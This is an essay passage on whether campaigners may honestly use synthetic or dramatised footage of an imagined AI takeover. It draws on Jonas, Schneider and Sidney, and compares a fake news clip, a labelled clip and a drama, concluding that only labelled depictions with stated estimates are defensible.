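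Stalin's staff removed comrades who had fallen out of favour from photographs, and courts were already dealing with fake double exposures in the 1860s, as Starling Lab (2026) points out. People still went on using photographs as evidence, which is some reason for calm. Rini (2020) answered this argument by saying that people had been able to check photographs against video, and that nobody could produce a convincing fake video overnight. That is now possible, so the worry is more serious. If technical checks fail, people will have to rely more on who vouches for a recording, and Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, argues for strengthening institutional rather than digital backstops. In that case, a broadcaster that publishes invented news reports damages the reputation its viewers will need to rely on.

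One takeover film can do only a little of this damage. Audiences have watched disaster films alongside newsreels for generations without losing trust in the newsreels. A film that people dispute would do more harm. In May 2018 the Flemish Socialist Party posted a fake video of Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave environmental treaties. The party later said it had wanted to start a conversation and had not meant to fool anyone, but Rini reports that some commenters seem to have believed the video.

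### A duty to imagine

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave what may be the best defence of frightening pictures. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology can do harm so large and so distant that nobody has experienced anything like it. People usually find out what they value when they see it threatened, so when a threat has no precedent, they have to imagine the harm instead. Jonas called this way of finding out what needs protecting the heuristics of fear.

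Hans Jonas thought we have a duty to picture the long-term effects of what we are doing, and then a duty to make ourselves feel appropriately about them, because the fate of people not yet born does not frighten us by itself. He thought that serious science fiction could help with this and named Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A film-maker could reasonably say that a scene of AI takeover helps in the same way.

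But Jonas was describing people who deliberately work up an informed fear. Someone who scrolls past a clip of dead drones and empty cars has done none of that work, and someone who believes the clip is real is not imagining anything. Jonas also separated finding out what we value from deciding what to do. He thought a mere possibility was enough for the first, but that uncertain forecasts were a poor basis for the second. To connect the two, he needed an extra rule that we should give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss when the stakes are this high. A viewer can accept the need to imagine a takeover and still reject that rule.

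Jonas's heuristics of fear does not guarantee honesty either. Later in the book, he wonders uneasily whether politics might one day have to save humanity through something like Plato's "noble lie", a useful falsehood that rulers tell the public.

An older defence of fiction is Philip Sidney's sixteenth-century argument that the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth". Nobody accuses Huxley of lying because he set *Brave New World* in the year 2540. This defence covers the events in a story, but a campaign film that ends by asking for a law also affirms that the danger is real enough to justify the law and that the law would reduce it. Those claims need support like any others, and the film-maker can't avoid providing it by calling them fiction.

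Defenders can also argue that dry wording can be dishonest. A report that mentions "a 5% probability of existential outcomes" may be accurate and still leave a busy official thinking that little is at stake. A writer who knows that readers will skim over the phrase and uses it anyway is understating the risk.

That is a good argument for helping people feel how bad an event would be, which a scene can do honestly even though it is not evidence that the event is likely. But a picture of a single avenue conveys severity imperfectly, because it looks the same whether the people of one city have died or the people of every city have. The viewer may be horrified without grasping the difference between a terrible disaster and the end of humanity.

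### Schneider's double bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, in a passage his critics have quoted ever since. He said that he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth as scientists, with all the doubts and caveats, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the danger. That required public support, and therefore media coverage, so they had to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He called this a double ethical bind and said each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", which he hoped meant "being both".

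Critics often left out the last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon printed a version in which Schneider seemed to advise scientists to stretch the truth, advice he had not given. Schneider replied that he rejected the idea that the end justifies the means. He proposed using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and backing up each short statement with longer articles and books that included the caveats.

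Schneider's critics were unfair to him, but they were partly right. Taken alone, his sentence about scary scenarios presents leaving out doubts as a practical necessity, and his hope of being both honest and effective doesn't tell anyone what to do when the two conflict. His later advice to convey both urgency and uncertainty is much better because a film-maker can follow it. Christiano's "coin flip" conveys both, provided the speaker also says what the coin decides, while a picture of an empty avenue conveys only urgency. A film-maker who puts the risk at 10% could show the same avenue ten times, with ordinary morning traffic in nine of them.

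Of Schneider's two pieces of advice, the one about the short version matters more. Few viewers of an advertisement will read the longer documents, so the short version has to be fair by itself.

### One avenue, three films

Suppose a campaigner makes three versions of the avenue scene. The news version has a reporter's voice, a channel logo and today's date. The labelled version shows this text throughout: "Imagined scene. The writers put the chance of events like these by 2040 at 2%." The drama uses the same shot in a feature film, in which a surviving nurse walks down the avenue looking for her brother.

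| Objection | News version | Labelled version | Drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film-maker gains trust that belongs to real footage | Survives | Mostly answered, while the label stays attached | Mostly answered |
| Viewers treat the scene as a precedent | Survives, since they think it happened | Weaker, because they also get an estimate | Survives |
| The method would work as well for a false cause | Survives | Partly answered, because critics can dispute the estimate | Survives |
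| The film makes real recordings easier to doubt | Survives | A small effect | A very small effect |

None of the defences justifies the news version, because it affirms something false and Jonas's duty to imagine does not apply to people who think they are watching the news. Changing the date to 2034 would keep attentive viewers from being deceived, but not anyone who sees a copy with the date cropped out.

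The drama can mislead viewers even though it deceives nobody about what happened. The films in Yudkowsky's essay were all dramas that nobody had mistaken for fact. A drama has to follow somebody, so the avenue must have a survivor, and a viewer who later thinks about AI risk may picture a world in which brave people come through it. This is a reason not to use a drama as an argument, but not a reason to stop anyone from making one, since a novelist or director owes the audience a good story rather than a forecast. It becomes a problem if a campaign group shows the drama and then asks the audience to sign a petition.

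The labelled version is better because opponents can ask how the writers arrived at the 2% estimate. The writers then need reasons, which restores some of the advantage that, according to Slate Star Codex, the side with better evidence has. A dishonest campaigner could still write 60%, but that would be an ordinary false claim, which people already know how to argue about and which is much easier to refute than a frightening mood. Viewers may still remember the avenue and forget the 2%. Even if they remembered the number, the scene would probably still have some influence on them, as deepfakes did in the tests of deepfake warnings.

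### If the other side made the film

Campaigners can check their own standards by imagining their opponents using the same technique. A group that wants faster AI development might generate a photorealistic clip of a hospital ward in 2034, where a girl holds her mother's hand while the monitor slows. The caption reads, "AI would have found the cure in 2031. Governments paused it in 2028." Would a campaigner who made the avenue clip accept this one?

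Most would probably object, with good reason. Nobody knows whether AI would have found the cure or whether doctors could have tested it in time, yet the picture of the ward shows the mother's death as the certain result of a pause. Suppose the disease kills 400,000 people a year, and there is a 10% chance that a two-year pause delays a cure by the full two years. The expected toll of the pause is then 80,000 deaths, which is a serious argument against it. But there is a 90% chance that the pause makes no difference to the mother.

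All these complaints also apply to the avenue. Nobody knows that a superintelligence would want to kill people or could do it, and the film again shows one uncertain outcome as if it were settled. A campaigner who rejects the ward for these reasons has to reject the avenue too, or fix it.

The ward scene has one advantage over the other scene, which is that it need not be synthetic. People die of incurable diseases every day, so the group could film a real family with their consent. The footage would be evidence of suffering but not evidence about AI, because film cannot show what a pause prevented. A rule against synthetic depictions would permit this film, even though its main claim would be as unsupported as the synthetic version's.

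The campaigner might answer that medicine can recover from a delay but humanity cannot recover from extinction, and Jonas would give the extinction warning priority for that reason. This is a sensible argument about which danger to guard against first, but it doesn't justify describing either danger less accurately. Someone who thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that a pause would certainly cause deaths could use the same reasoning to excuse a misleading picture of a hospital ward.

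A fair-minded campaigner could accept a ward scene labelled as imagined, with the group's estimate on screen, and answer it by disputing the estimate. The same campaigner can make the avenue scene on the same terms. The test works less well for people who accept dishonest tactics from both sides. Two propagandists could pass it by tolerating each other's fake news reports, while both deceived viewers who never agreed to this.
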